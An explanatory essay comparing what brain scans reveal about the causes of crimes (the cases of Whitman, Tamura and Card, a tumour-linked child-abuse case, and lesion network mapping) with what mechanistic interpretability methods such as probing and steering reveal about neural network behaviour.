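# Explaining Human Crimes from Brain Scans and AI Behaviour from Neural Networks

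## What it takes to explain a decision

Neurolaw is the study of what brain science can contribute to legal questions, such as whether a defendant was responsible for a crime. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains the behaviour of an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, by its internal parts and computations. Both fields deal with opacity, the condition of a system whose decisions observers cannot understand from what they can see of it. Brain science has the longer record with this problem, and some people take that record as a forecast for AI. Written out in steps, their argument goes like this:

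1. Every decision a person makes has physical causes in that person's brain.
2. Yet examining an offender's brain does not tell anyone why that person committed the crime.
3. A large neural network is similarly complex.
4. Examining a network will therefore not explain why an AI system behaved as it did.
5. Nobody, therefore, can reliably correct that behaviour.

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes a closely related argument. It points out that drivers often cannot say why they chose one parking spot over the next, because too many unconscious factors went into the choice. It argues that frontier AI models are now about as complex as human thought, so a step-by-step account of their reasoning is probably out of reach too. But it rejects step 5, the last step of the argument, because it holds that engineers can change what a model does by working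 on its internal representations, without a detailed account of the mechanism.

Step 1 is a factual claim that few neuroscientists would dispute, though it is easy to overstate. *From Neuroscience to Law* accepts that the mind may be wholly physical but denies that it reduces to states of the body alone, because other physical facts about people and their interactions also matter. Step 3 is also factual, once someone specifies what to count. A human brain has roughly 80 to 100 billion neurons, according to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Neuroscience* (2025), a chapter written for American judges, and large neural networks have billions of adjustable numbers. Neither count measures how hard the system is to describe in terms a person can follow. Step 5 is a factual claim about repair. But nobody can test Steps 2 and 4 without first settling what "explain" means.

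### Reasons and causes

Suppose Ruth, who works the till at a garden centre, takes £300 from it one Friday evening. Her rent is due on Monday. Two years ago a car accident injured the front of her brain. The manager had left the cash drawer unlocked, and Ruth had stolen from an earlier employer. Why did she take the money?

One answer gives Ruth's reason, which is what she thought counted in favour of taking the cash. She wanted to keep her flat and thought the money would let her. Another answer gives a cause, something without which the theft would not have happened or would have been less likely. The injury may be a cause, if Ruth would have resisted the temptation without it, but it was not one of her reasons for taking the cash.

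Philosophers disagree about how far apart these two answers are. In an essay first published in 1963 and reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) analysed a reason as a pair consisting of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. He argued that the pair also causes the action. He was opposing philosophers, many of them inspired by the later Wittgenstein, who thought that giving a reason redescribes an act so that it fits a familiar pattern of aims, rules and customs, without saying anything about its causes. Davidson agreed that reasons redescribe acts, but he objected that someone can have a reason for an act, and perform it, but not for that reason. Say Ruth also hated her manager and liked the idea of getting him into trouble. Either motive makes the theft intelligible, and perhaps only one of them moved her. To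 say which one did, we need the word "because", and Davidson saw no way to account for that word without causation.

If Davidson is right, facts about what went on inside Ruth bear on what her reason was. But in a later essay in the same volume, he argued that although mental and physical events cause one another, no strict laws cover events described in psychological terms. A complete record of Ruth's neurons on that Friday might therefore include the event that was her decision, but there might be no exact rule for inferring from the record that she wanted to keep her flat, and better instruments would not solve that problem.

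The word "reason" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes reasons that justify an act, reasons that motivate the agent and reasons that explain what happened, and uses Othello as an example. Nothing justifies his killing Desdemona. Her supposed infidelity, which never took place, motivates him, and his belief in it explains the killing. If Ruth had misread the date on her landlord's letter, the same distinctions would apply to her case.

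A court would ask a different question about Ruth. *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience* (Bigenwald and Chambon, 2019) explains that criminal responsibility depends on the act and the accused's state of mind, not on what caused the behaviour. It quotes the legal scholar Stephen Morse: "Brains are not responsible. Acting people are." *Brain and Blame* (1996) adds that even a pathological cause does not excuse someone by itself, whereas an incapacity for rationality does. Ruth could therefore be fully guilty even if her injury was a cause of the theft, so a court's indifference to a brain scan is weak evidence that the scan revealed nothing about causes.

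### One act, or acts of a kind

A single-act explanation is an account of why a particular agent did a particular thing on a particular occasion, such as why Ruth took the money that Friday. An explanation of why people with injuries like hers steal is about a tendency. It may be well supported and still not explain what Ruth did, since many people with the same injury never steal and many thieves have no injury. Group-to-individual inference is reasoning from a finding about a group to a claim about one of its members. *Off-Label Neuroimaging* (Moriarty, 2026) lists it among the standing problems with brain images in court.

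Explaining a particular crime by brain damage takes several steps. Researchers can link a brain region to a function such as impulse control, and can test that function in a defendant with psychological tests. But according to *Translational Application of a Neuro-Scientific Multi-Modal Approach Into Forensic Psychiatric Evaluation*, no brain region is specific to criminal violence. Linking the weakened function to the crime is a separate step that requires evidence a brain scan cannot provide.

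The same division applies to AI. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that interpretability researchers want to explain how a network generalises, meaning how it uses patterns from its training to handle cases it has never met. That is a question about the network's tendencies, while a user who asks why a chatbot gave one strange answer wants a narrower explanation of that answer alone.

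How much an explanation has to cover depends on whether it is meant to explain everything a model does or only one output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a good explanation as a kind of compression, shorter than the data and helpful to someone trying to understand them. AI Frontiers' commentary objects that a modern model fills terabytes and need not have been so large if a paragraph could capture its behaviour. This objection has some force against a short explanation of everything a model does, but less against an explanation of one output, which can leave out whatever did not affect that output.

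### Predicting, explaining and correcting

Ruth's employer could have predicted the theft from her record. But the record contains nothing about her rent, and the prediction would have been just as accurate if she had stolen for a different reason. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare predictions without explanations to an oracle's prophecies. They also point out that two procedures can give the same outputs by different steps, so a description that matches a network's behaviour perfectly may still be wrong about how the network produces it.

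Correction is a third aim, but it does not always require an explanation. A lock on the drawer would have prevented the theft whatever Ruth's reasons were. Nor is an explanation always enough, since fully understanding Ruth's arrears would not have paid them. Many medical treatments work without being fully understood. In deep brain stimulation, which surgeons use to treat Parkinson's disease, an implanted lead delivers an electric current to the brain. The National Academies' guide says that precisely how this affects brain function remains unclear. Step 5 therefore cannot rest on a general rule that nobody can fix what nobody can explain, and depends instead on the word "reliably". Patients sometimes respond to the stimulation in unpredictable ways, and observed side effects include compulsive gambling and hallucinations.

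### What brain scans measure

A structural scan is an image of the brain's anatomy, which can show a tumour, a cyst or an injury such as Ruth's. A CAT scan builds this image from X-rays taken at many angles. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnetic field and radio pulses to detect hydrogen nuclei, most of them in water. It distinguishes soft tissues much better than a CAT scan does and shows detail down to about a millimetre. Neither kind of image directly records what the brain is doing. When John Hinckley Jr. stood trial in 1982 for trying to assassinate President Reagan, the court saw a CAT scan with widened grooves in the surface of his brain, offered as evidence that the brain had shrunk, but the scan could not show what he was thinking when he fired.

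Positron emission tomography (PET) measures activity, but slowly. Technicians inject a radioactive tracer, often a modified form of glucose, which takes about an hour to collect where cells use the most energy. Each decaying atom emits a positron, which travels a millimetre or two before it meets an electron and produces the radiation that the scanner detects. The image is therefore slightly blurred, and it sums activity over many minutes. Doctors use PET for brain tumours and for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. American criminal courts also often admit it to explain diminished responsibility, though Moriarty writes that there is little agreement on its reliability for this purpose.

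Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, measures neural activity indirectly, by detecting the change in blood oxygen when fresh blood flows to neurons that are working harder. Neurons fire in milliseconds, but the blood takes several seconds to respond. The computer divides the brain into cubes a few millimetres on a side, called voxels, and each voxel pools the blood supply of thousands or even millions of neurons. Because the signal is weak, experimenters usually have a volunteer repeat the same kind of task many times and combine the results. Researchers have had trouble replicating many fMRI findings, and it takes a further step, called reverse inference, to get from an active region to a particular mental process. In American courts, according to Moriarty, litigants have offered fMRI only for lie detection, without success.

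Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the timing of brain activity to the millisecond, but it locates that activity poorly because infinitely many arrangements of sources inside the brain could produce the same pattern at the scalp. To record single neurons, a surgeon has to implant electrodes, and the National Academies report that current arrays have about a hundred electrodes.

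The timing of a brain scan matters as much as its resolution. Defendants enter the scanner weeks or years after the crime, so even a perfect image would show the brain at the time of the scan, and someone would still have to infer its state during the crime.

### What researchers read and change in a network

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a series of layers that adjust them based on the surrounding text, and produces a probability for every possible next token. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "bat", whose numbers may at first suggest both sport and animals, then lose the animal part if "baseball" came earlier. A model's weights are the numbers it learned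 in training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the values it computes from one input using those weights. Very loosely, weights correspond to the wiring of a brain and activations to its activity at a given moment.

An artificial neuron rarely has a clear meaning. Keller and Eisenmann describe an attempt to have GPT-4 write a plain description of what each neuron in the older GPT-2 responds to. The descriptions fitted well for more than a thousand neurons but failed for the vast majority, partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activations that stand for something a person can name and are usually spread over many neurons. One common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to redescribe the first one's activations as a small number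 of active features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn that the same activity can break down into features in more than one way.

Probing means reading information out of activations. In an experiment that Keller and Eisenmann review, researchers ran true and false statements through Llama-3-8B, a small open model, recorded its activations, and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart. Using activations from the twelfth layer, the classifier labelled 94% of new statements correctly. Probing is essentially borrowed from brain imaging, where it is called multi-voxel pattern analysis. The arithmetic is the same, but the data are much better. A typical fMRI voxel of 27 cubic millimetres averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, while a probe can use the exact value of every artificial neuron in a layer.

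The borrowed method keeps an old weakness, because a classifier can extract information that the system does not use. Scientists can decode the category of object a person is seeing from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will sort the objects. Keller and Eisenmann conclude from the Llama result that the model determines in its early to middle layers whether a statement is true, even when it goes on to give a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues would ask for more evidence that the model uses the information the classifier extracts.

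Finding out what a system uses requires an intervention, which means changing one part of the system or its situation to see how its behaviour changes. Steering adds or removes a feature while a model runs, in order to change what the model does. If the behaviour shifts, the feature matters, but its job may still be unclear. Hu and colleagues draw a parallel with songbirds. Temporarily silencing one brain region in a zebra finch stops its singing at once because it disturbs other circuits further along, but the song comes back after permanent damage to the same region. Similarly, when a researcher switches off one component of a neural network, later components partly make up for it.

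Experimenters can intervene on human brains only within narrow limits. Transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses a magnetic coil held against the head, disrupts an area about two centimetres across for between a fraction of a second and some minutes. Researchers cannot ethically destroy brain tissue for an experiment, so what they know about lasting damage comes from accidents, disease and necessary surgery. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers can observe a neural network exactly, repeat experiments perfectly and intervene at any point, but add that networks have still been hard to understand.

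| | Living human brain | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| **Observe** | Anatomy in fine detail; activity as blood flow or energy use, pooled over thousands to millions of neurons; single neurons only through implants, about a hundred electrodes at a time | Every weight and every activation, exactly |
| **Alter** | A patch about two centimetres wide, briefly, from outside the head; a small area around an implanted lead; permanent changes only through illness, injury or treatment | Any weight or activation, at any step and by any amount |
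| **Repeat** | Similar tasks, with a brain that has changed in the meantime; never the original act | The same computation on the same input, as often as the researcher likes |

The right-hand column applies only to people who have the model's weights. For many commercial systems, those people are the company's staff and anyone they give access to, and everyone else sees only what the system writes. To repeat a run exactly, the researcher must also fix the random draw that a language model usually uses to pick each token.

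## Two gunmen whose brains were examined after death

An autopsy can reveal brain damage too fine for a scan to show, because a pathologist can slice and stain the tissue and examine it under a microscope. Two American gunmen, Charles Whitman in 1966 and Shane Tamura in 2025, left notes asking for someone to examine their brains after they died. Pathologists found disease in both brains, but the official experts in both cases declined to say that it explained the killings.

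### Shane Tamura

Tamura was 27 and worked at a casino in Las Vegas. He had played American football in high school but never professionally. Just before 6:30 pm on 28 July 2025, he double-parked outside 345 Park Avenue in Manhattan, which houses the National Football League (NFL) headquarters, and walked in with a rifle. *Shane Tamura, gunman in shooting at NFL headquarters, had CTE* (ABC News, 2025) reports that he shot everyone he hit in the lobby in less than thirty seconds. He killed police officer Didarul Islam, security guard Aland Etienne and Wesley LePatner, an executive at the investment company Blackstone, and wounded an NFL employee. He then took a lift to the 33rd floor, where he killed Julia Hyman, who worked for the building's owner, and shot himself in the chest. Police believe he was looking for the NFL's offices and took the wrong lift. *I miss my father so much* (Lane,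 2026), published on the first anniversary of the attack, reports that Zohran Mamdani, the city's mayor, called it New York's worst mass shooting in 25 years.

Police found three handwritten pages in Tamura's wallet. In them he claimed to have chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE) and wrote, "Study my brain please." CTE is a degenerative disease in which abnormal tau protein builds up in the brain. Researchers link it to repeated blows to the head, and doctors can diagnose it with certainty only after death.

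On 26 September 2025, New York City's medical examiner announced that the office's neuropathologists had found "unambiguous diagnostic evidence of Chronic Traumatic Encephalopathy" in Tamura's brain. They classed it as "low-stage CTE, according to current consensus criteria". The office said that "the physical and mental manifestations of CTE remain under study". It reached no conclusion about what caused the disease, and it did not say that the disease had played any part in the shooting. Its spokeswoman told reporters that the office could not say how the condition factored in. *Park Avenue mass shooter Shane Tamura had CTE, NYC Medical Examiner finds* (Parascandola and Tracy) quotes her as saying that the office was "just answering the question" of whether he had it. No later official finding appears to go further.

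Outside specialists were also cautious. Daniel Daneshvar, who heads brain injury rehabilitation at Harvard, told the Associated Press that even low-stage CTE could change behaviour and impair impulse control. But he said that working out which process is responsible for a person's actions "is not something we're able to do". While the analysis was still under way, Chris Nowinski, a neuroscientist whose name Tamura had written in the note, predicted in CBS News' *As medical examiner analyzes brain of gunman in NYC office shooting* that nothing in Tamura's brain would ever be "the reason for what happened", because human behaviour is "far too complex for that".

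Daneshvar described what experts cannot do at present, which leaves open whether better methods would help. Nowinski blamed complexity itself. The autopsy could not test that claim, because the medical examiner was looking for a disease, not an explanation of the attack. Nowinski also set a demanding standard by referring to "the reason" for the shooting. CTE could fall short of that standard and still be one of several causes, in the sense that Tamura would not have done it with a healthy brain.

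### Charles Whitman

Whitman was a student at the University of Texas and a former Marine. He killed his mother and his wife during the night before 1 August 1966. The next day he carried several guns to the top of the university's tower and fired on people below for 96 minutes. According to a feature in The Daily Texan, the student newspaper, he killed 13 people on campus and injured more than 30 before police killed him.

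Michigan Public (2016) quotes a note in which he wrote, "I don't really understand myself these days", and complained of "many unusual and irrational thoughts". He asked for an autopsy because he was convinced it would show a physical disorder.

The autopsy found a brain tumour, but the first report, which SchoolShooters.info's *Charles Whitman* reproduces, noted "no correlation with psychosis". Governor John Connally asked for a wider medical inquiry, and his committee of medical and psychiatric experts reported on 8 September. The Daily Texan (2016) has republished its news story from that month. The committee called the tumour highly malignant, and Kenneth Earle, chief neuropathologist at the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology, thought it would have killed Whitman within a year without treatment. The committee wrote that the relationship between the tumour and Whitman's actions "cannot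 be established with clarity", but that the tumour "conceivably could have contributed to his inability to control his emotions and actions".

The second statement assumes that Whitman could not control himself, which is disputed. Gary Lavergne, who wrote a book about the case, pointed out that Whitman spent 48 hours making a series of decisions in the right order to reach a goal. If a tumour took control of him, Lavergne asked, when did this "seizure" start? American Heritage's *1966 Twenty-five Years Ago* also recounts that on 29 March, months before the shooting, Whitman told a psychiatrist at the university's counselling service about thoughts of climbing the tower "with a deer rifle" to shoot people.

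Lavergne's argument is strong against a sudden fit of violence but much weaker against a tumour that gradually changed Whitman's mood or weakened his restraint, since someone in that condition could still plan. Michael Koenigs, an expert on brain lesions, told The Daily Texan that the tumour pressed on the amygdala, a region involved in fear and aggression. He thought it was unlikely to have set off a psychotic rage but could have made Whitman a bit more aggressive or less empathetic. N. Bradley Keele, who studies the amygdala, thought the tumour was probably not an important contributing factor. He pointed instead to Whitman's abusive childhood home and his earlier violence towards his wife.

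The committee described several other possible causes, including Whitman's years of growing isolation, his distress over his parents' separation, his hostility towards his father, and the stimulants he took to meet academic deadlines, although it found no evidence of drug toxicity on the day. It had little evidence for choosing among these causes, and it could not make a formal psychiatric diagnosis because nobody had evaluated him recently. Modern instruments are unlikely to help, because his brain may be among those that university employees reportedly disposed of in 2002.

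### Robert Card

In October 2023 Robert Card, an Army reservist, killed 18 people and himself in Lewiston, Maine. He had been an instructor at a hand grenade range, where he was exposed to thousands of blasts. According to Boston University's CTE Center, the neuropathologist Ann McKee and her colleagues found extensive damage to his white matter, the nerve fibres that connect different parts of the brain, but no chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE). McKee said that routine scans of living patients usually miss such white matter injuries.

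She was more willing than New York's medical examiner to discuss effects. She could not be certain, but said that brain injury "likely played a role in his symptoms", meaning the changes in Card's behaviour over his last ten months. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) noted that she did not connect the injury to the shooting itself. But she told the university that she had seen similar behaviour, including violent acts, in other people with the same kinds of injury. Card's family said that the damage "does not fully explain Robert's actions".

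That leaves a gap between his symptoms and his act, since many people are sleepless and agitated and never shoot anyone.

### From the group to the individual

In *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014) describe this gap as a general problem for courts. Scientists mostly study groups and report statistics, whereas a court has to decide about one person. For example, research may show that benzene, an industrial chemical, causes leukaemia, but a jury needs to know whether it caused a particular plaintiff's leukaemia. The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience calls that question "exceedingly difficult" in a brief.

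Faigman and his co-authors call testimony about the general finding "framework" evidence, and testimony that applies it to the case at hand "diagnostic" evidence. They argue that courts should judge the two by different standards, because an expert may be well qualified to explain the general finding but have no sound method for applying it to the case. Whether Tamura had CTE and whether CTE caused him to kill are separate diagnostic questions. The medical examiner answered the first using agreed criteria for what the disease looks like in tissue, but no such criteria exist for the second.

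The link between chronic traumatic encephalopathy and violence is itself uncertain. *Clinical subtypes of chronic traumatic encephalopathy*, a 2014 review of 202 published cases, lists explosivity and violence among the disease's features. However, doctors do not publish cases at random, and the cases vary widely. Of 41 published in the twentieth century, 17 involved a history of aggression or violence, but *Risk for Misdiagnosing Chronic Traumatic Encephalopathy in Men With Anger Control Problems* notes that other boxers in the same literature were euphoric or childlike.

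Brain banks have a similar weakness. A well-known study found CTE in 177 of 202 former football players, but its researchers acknowledged that families may be more likely to donate a brain if the player had been unwell, according to Michigan Public's *The Manhattan gunman believed he had CTE. What does that mean?* (2025). We therefore can't use this figure to estimate how common CTE is among players, let alone how many people with CTE are violent.

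The most useful evidence probably comes from *Chronic Traumatic Encephalopathy, Family History of Mental Illness, and Aggression* (Uretsky, Nair and colleagues, 2024). Uretsky and colleagues suspected that CTE matters mainly in people who are already at risk, and they examined records of 845 deceased men, most of them athletes or veterans. Men who had both CTE and a parent, sibling or child with mental illness appeared more likely to have been aggressive (Healio, 2024). That would explain why recent studies of CTE alone had not found more aggression in people with more tau damage. But the researchers measured aggression with an 11-item questionnaire, and a high score on it is very different from committing mass murder.

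### A worked count

This count shows how much a reliable figure would help. **Every number in it is illustrative**, because nobody knows whether CTE raises the rate of killing, or by how much.

If 50 out of 100,000 men without CTE killed someone over ten years, and low-stage CTE tripled that rate, then 150 out of 100,000 otherwise identical men with low-stage CTE would kill someone. The other 99,850 would not, so anyone who predicted a killing from the diagnosis alone would nearly always be wrong.

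There are 150 killers among the men with CTE, and we would expect 50 without the disease. The disease therefore made the difference between killing and not killing for at least 100 of the 150, or two-thirds. In general, if a condition multiplies the rate by R, and R is more than 1, this minimum share is (R − 1)/R.

| If CTE multiplies the rate by | Killers among 100,000 men with CTE | Killers beyond the expected 50 | Share of these killers for whom CTE made the difference (at least) | Men with CTE who kill nobody |
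|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 60 | 10 | 17% | 99.94% |
| 3 | 150 | 100 | 67% | 99.85% |
| 10 | 500 | 450 | 90% | 99.50% |

Almost nobody with CTE kills, but that does not rule out CTE as the cause of Tamura's attack. In the bottom row of the table, 99.5% of the men are harmless, yet the disease made the difference for nine out of ten of those who killed. How rarely people with a finding kill determines how well the finding predicts killing, but whether it caused a particular killing depends much more on R.

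The share is a minimum because the disease might also prevent some killings. Nowinski said that some people with CTE become more apathetic. If apathy stopped 20 of the 50 men who would have killed without the disease, only 30 of the 150 killers would have killed without it, and the other 120 killed because of it.

In practice, researchers would struggle to measure R. They cannot diagnose CTE in living people, so they cannot follow groups with and without it over time. They would also have trouble finding men who differed only in whether they had CTE, since blows to the head can do harm without causing it. Even an exact value of R would not show whether the disease made the difference in Tamura's case. If R were 3, the group figures would imply at least a two-in-three chance that it did.

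If researchers narrowed the group to men more like Tamura, with depression, migraines and access to a rifle, it would shrink until he was the only one left and there was no rate to calculate. Ideally, we would see what he would have done that Monday with a healthy brain. Researchers can do something like this with a neural network. In people, the closest equivalent is to treat the brain and see whether behaviour changes, as one man's did after surgeons removed a brain tumour, but this is no longer possible by the time of an autopsy.

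### What Tamura's note added

In his note, which Fuller quotes in Newsday, Tamura accused the league of having "knowingly concealed the dangers to our brains to maximize profits". This grievance explains why a man from Las Vegas went to that particular building. His request for a study of his brain also shows that he expected to die. The tau in his brain would presumably have looked the same if he had blamed his coach, or nobody.

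Tamura had bought a revolver on 12 June, more than six weeks before the attack. His supervisor at the casino told investigators that he had sold Tamura the car and, for $1,400, the rifle (Margolin, Katersky and Hutchinson, 2025, *Manhattan mass shooting suspect Shane Tamura's Las Vegas activities investigated*). Tamura then missed a shift and drove for days, crossing Colorado on the Saturday and Nebraska and Iowa on the Sunday (CBS News, *Gunman in NYC office shooting left a note and many questions*). None of this looks like a momentary failure of impulse control, although, as with Whitman, a disease could have affected his mood or judgement for weeks.

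Tamura's belief that he had CTE could have motivated him whether or not it was true. His note would explain his choice of target equally well if the medical examiner had found a healthy brain. The disease could also have affected him even if he had never heard of it.

But the note does not settle why he killed. Investigators found a second note in his apartment, addressed to his parents, in which he wrote that when he looked into their eyes, "all I see is disappointment". He does not mention football in the passage that Margolin and colleagues quote. Tamura had also had mental health crises in 2022 and 2024. Perhaps he wanted to die for reasons that had little to do with the NFL, but blamed the league. This is Davidson's problem again, since either motive makes sense of what Tamura did. People can also be sincerely wrong about their own reasons.

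Even if the grievance was Tamura's reason, many others shared it. In a Harvard survey of 1,980 retired professional players, a third believed that they had CTE. Thousands of former players with neurological disorders, who had spent years in the NFL, took the league to court and reached a settlement. A grievance that many people hold cannot by itself explain why one of them picked up a rifle, just as a disease that many people have cannot. The grievance also doesn't explain everything Tamura did during the attack. While he was waiting in the lobby, a woman stepped out of the lift, and he let her walk past unharmed.

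## A man whose offending came and went with a brain tumour

In 2000 a schoolteacher in Virginia began collecting sex magazines and visiting pornographic websites, where much of the material he viewed showed children and adolescents. He was about 40 and had no record of sexual interest in children. He then made advances towards his young stepdaughter. His wife called the police, and a court convicted him of child molestation. He entered a twelve-step programme for sexual addiction but failed it because he could not stop asking for sexual favours.

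The day before his sentencing, he went to an emergency room with a headache. According to CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior*, he was thinking about suicide and talking about raping his landlady, and he propositioned the nurses. He had trouble with his balance and did not seem to care that he had urinated on himself. An MRI scan showed an egg-sized tumour displacing his right orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eye socket that helps inhibit behaviour.

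Surgeons removed the tumour a few days later, and his behaviour improved. He completed a Sexaholics Anonymous programme and eventually moved back in with his wife and stepdaughter. About a year later the headaches returned, and he secretly began to collect pornography again. Another MRI scan showed that the tumour had partly grown back. Surgeons operated again, and his urges subsided. His neurologists, Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow, published the case in the *Archives of Neurology* in 2003.

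### Why the regrowth matters

From the first scan alone, the doctors would have known that a man who had committed a crime also had a tumour, which is roughly what Governor Connally's committee knew about Whitman. Removing the tumour let them compare the same man with and without it.

But recovery after an operation can have other explanations. The man was facing prison, which gave him a strong motive to behave. He also attended a treatment programme, and *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* (Scarpazza, Finos and colleagues, 2021) lists medroxyprogesterone, a hormone sometimes prescribed to reduce sex drive, among his medicines. *Glioblastoma and new-onset criminal behaviors in a geriatric patient*, a case report from Switzerland, describes another recovery with more than one possible explanation. An elderly man with no earlier offences began committing crimes around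 the time he developed a malignant brain tumour, and he became calm and polite after radiotherapy and chemotherapy. By then he was also living in a specialised psychiatric ward, which could account for some of the change.

In the Virginia case, the regrowth makes these other explanations much less likely.

| Stage | Tumour | Behaviour | What else could explain the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2000 | Present, not yet discovered | Pornography, then advances towards his stepdaughter | A hidden interest, or a crisis in his life |
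| First operation | Removed | Urges subside | Fear of prison, medication, the treatment programme |
| About a year later | Partly regrown | Secret collecting of pornography | An ordinary relapse, or a lapse in treatment |
| Second operation | Removed again | Urges subside again | Fear of losing his family a second time |

Each explanation in the last column is plausible for its own row, but anyone who rejects the tumour as a cause needs several of them to be true, each at the right time. The relapse is especially hard to explain without the tumour. The man had just got his family back, so he had a strong incentive to stay away from pornography. He also seems to have started collecting it before the scan revealed the regrowth, so he was probably not acting on expectations set by his doctors, although his headaches may have made him suspect that the tumour was back.

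*From Neuroscience to Law* warns that a brain difference between offenders and other people may result from their behaviour rather than cause it. This is a serious problem for many imaging studies, but it doesn't apply to this case, because looking at pornography does not cause tumours.

This is one man, and nobody chose when the tumour regrew or kept the people judging his behaviour unaware of it. The relapse was also milder than the original offending. Neither CBS News nor *From Neuroscience to Law* mentions new advances towards a child. The tumour's removal and return are therefore direct evidence about his urges and his use of pornography, but only indirect evidence about the abuse of his stepdaughter. Even so, he very likely would not have abused her without the tumour, since the abuse began during the same change in his behaviour. If so, step 2 of the argument from brains to AI is too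 strong as a general claim, because examining and then treating this offender's brain identified a cause of his crime.

*From Neuroscience to Law* goes further and claims that the evidence points to the tumour "rather than the defendant" as the source of his actions. That doesn't clearly follow. He told his doctors that "the pleasure principle overrode" everything else, which means that he acted for a reason, even if the tumour explains why that reason won. The article itself admits that someone could regard the tumour as part of him, since it helped shape the brain with which he desired and chose.

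### Why this kind of offence?

Most people with frontal tumours never abuse a child. Patrick Kelly, who chaired neurosurgery at New York University Medical Center, told the Associated Press that he had seen tumours make people hyperactive, forgetful or apathetic, but never turn someone into a pedophile. Damage to the same part of the brain can also have the opposite effect. *From Neuroscience to Law* describes a man with a history of violence who shot himself through the jaw with a crossbow, injured his prefrontal cortex and became docile and "inappropriately cheerful".

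Burns thought the tumour might have released urges the man already had, but added, "we just don't know". The tumour might instead have created a new sexual interest, or it might have weakened his self-control in general, so that he pursued almost any sexual opportunity.

In *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia*, Joyal (2023) reviewed 64 published cases of acquired pedophilia, sexual behaviour towards children that results from brain disease or injury. He argues that it stems from general disinhibition, sometimes combined with a heightened sex drive. The patients, all but one of them men, were 52.8 years old on average when the behaviour began, whereas pedophilic preferences usually appear in adolescence or early adulthood. Most had also acted impulsively in other ways. Some shoplifted, hoarded or overate, one started chain-smoking, and many made advances to adults. The damage was mostly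 at the base of the frontal and temporal lobes, in regions associated with both sexual and impulsive behaviour.

Reports on 26 of the 64 patients recorded whether they had shown a sexual interest in children before the illness, and only five had. This counts against Burns's suggestion as a general account, though people have motives to hide such an interest, and there is no record for the other 38. The review also relies heavily on one 1947 article, which supplied 24 of the cases and described survivors of encephalitis lethargica, an epidemic brain inflammation.

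The Virginia teacher fits Joyal's account only in part. He solicited prostitutes and propositioned hospital staff, so his behaviour was not directed only at children. But Joyal's table lists no non-sexual impulsive behaviour for him, which looks more like a heightened sex drive than a general loss of restraint. Joyal also acknowledges that if brain damage simply removes restraint, women with similar damage should offend too, yet almost none appear in the literature. He suggests that hormones or genes may explain why.

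The offence is poor evidence of the man's sexual preference. *The Neurobiology and Psychology of Pedophilia* (Tenbergen, Wittfoth and colleagues, 2015) reports that only about half of the people who sexually abuse children have a sexual preference for them.

### Lesions in different places

Brain damage that can contribute to crime isn't in the same place each time, so Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, looked for a shared brain network instead. They applied a method called lesion network mapping to 17 published cases of people who began to commit crimes after a brain lesion, which is a localised area of damage that can be caused by, for example, a stroke or tumour.

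Researchers first trace each patient's lesion onto a standard brain. They then use a connectome, a map of which regions' activity rises and falls together, to find the regions normally connected to the damaged spot. The connectome in this case was built from fMRI scans of 1,000 healthy people, and the researchers don't measure connections in the patients' own brains. Finally, they overlay the sets of connected regions and look for regions that recur across patients.

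Darby and colleagues found that the 17 lesions were in different places but all connected to one network. Its regions are involved in moral judgement, weighing the value of options and working out what other people think, but not in empathy or cognitive control. This pattern of connections differed from those of lesions that cause four other neuropsychiatric syndromes. It also appeared in 23 other cases, where it was less certain whether the lesion came before the crime.

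Michael Fox, a co-author, said in Harvard Gazette's *Harvard researchers intrigued by possible link between brain lesions, criminal behavior* (2017) that the finding's value for predicting criminal behaviour was unknown, and his team stressed that many people with lesions in the network never commit a crime. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert added that doctors tend to write up a case only when they find a lesion that seems to explain the behaviour. *The origins of evil* reanalysed the same 17 lesions with data from 143 fMRI experiments and found only weak overlap between the individual maps, at most 29.4%.

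A more basic criticism appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in January 2026. Martijn van den Heuvel, a neuroscientist in Amsterdam, had noticed that published maps for psychosis, addiction, migraine and vertigo looked nearly the same. According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, his team then ran the method on imaginary lesions at random locations and got essentially the same map. More than 200 studies and at least seven clinical trials have used the method.

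A simplified version of the mathematics shows how this could happen. Let the connectome be a table C, in which the entry C<sub>ij</sub> gives the strength of the connection between regions i and j. The map for a lesion in region j is then column j of the table. Combining patients means adding up their columns, so region i receives the total

S<sub>i</sub> = C<sub>i1</sub>n<sub>1</sub> + C<sub>i2</sub>n<sub>2</sub> + C<sub>i3</sub>n<sub>3</sub> + …

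where n<sub>j</sub> is the number of patients with damage in region j. If the lesions are spread evenly over the brain, every n<sub>j</sub> is about the same, and S<sub>i</sub> mostly measures how well connected region i is in healthy people. The disease has almost no influence on the result. In the same way, someone who listed the direct flights from fifty randomly chosen European airports would find London near the top, whatever the fifty airports had in common.

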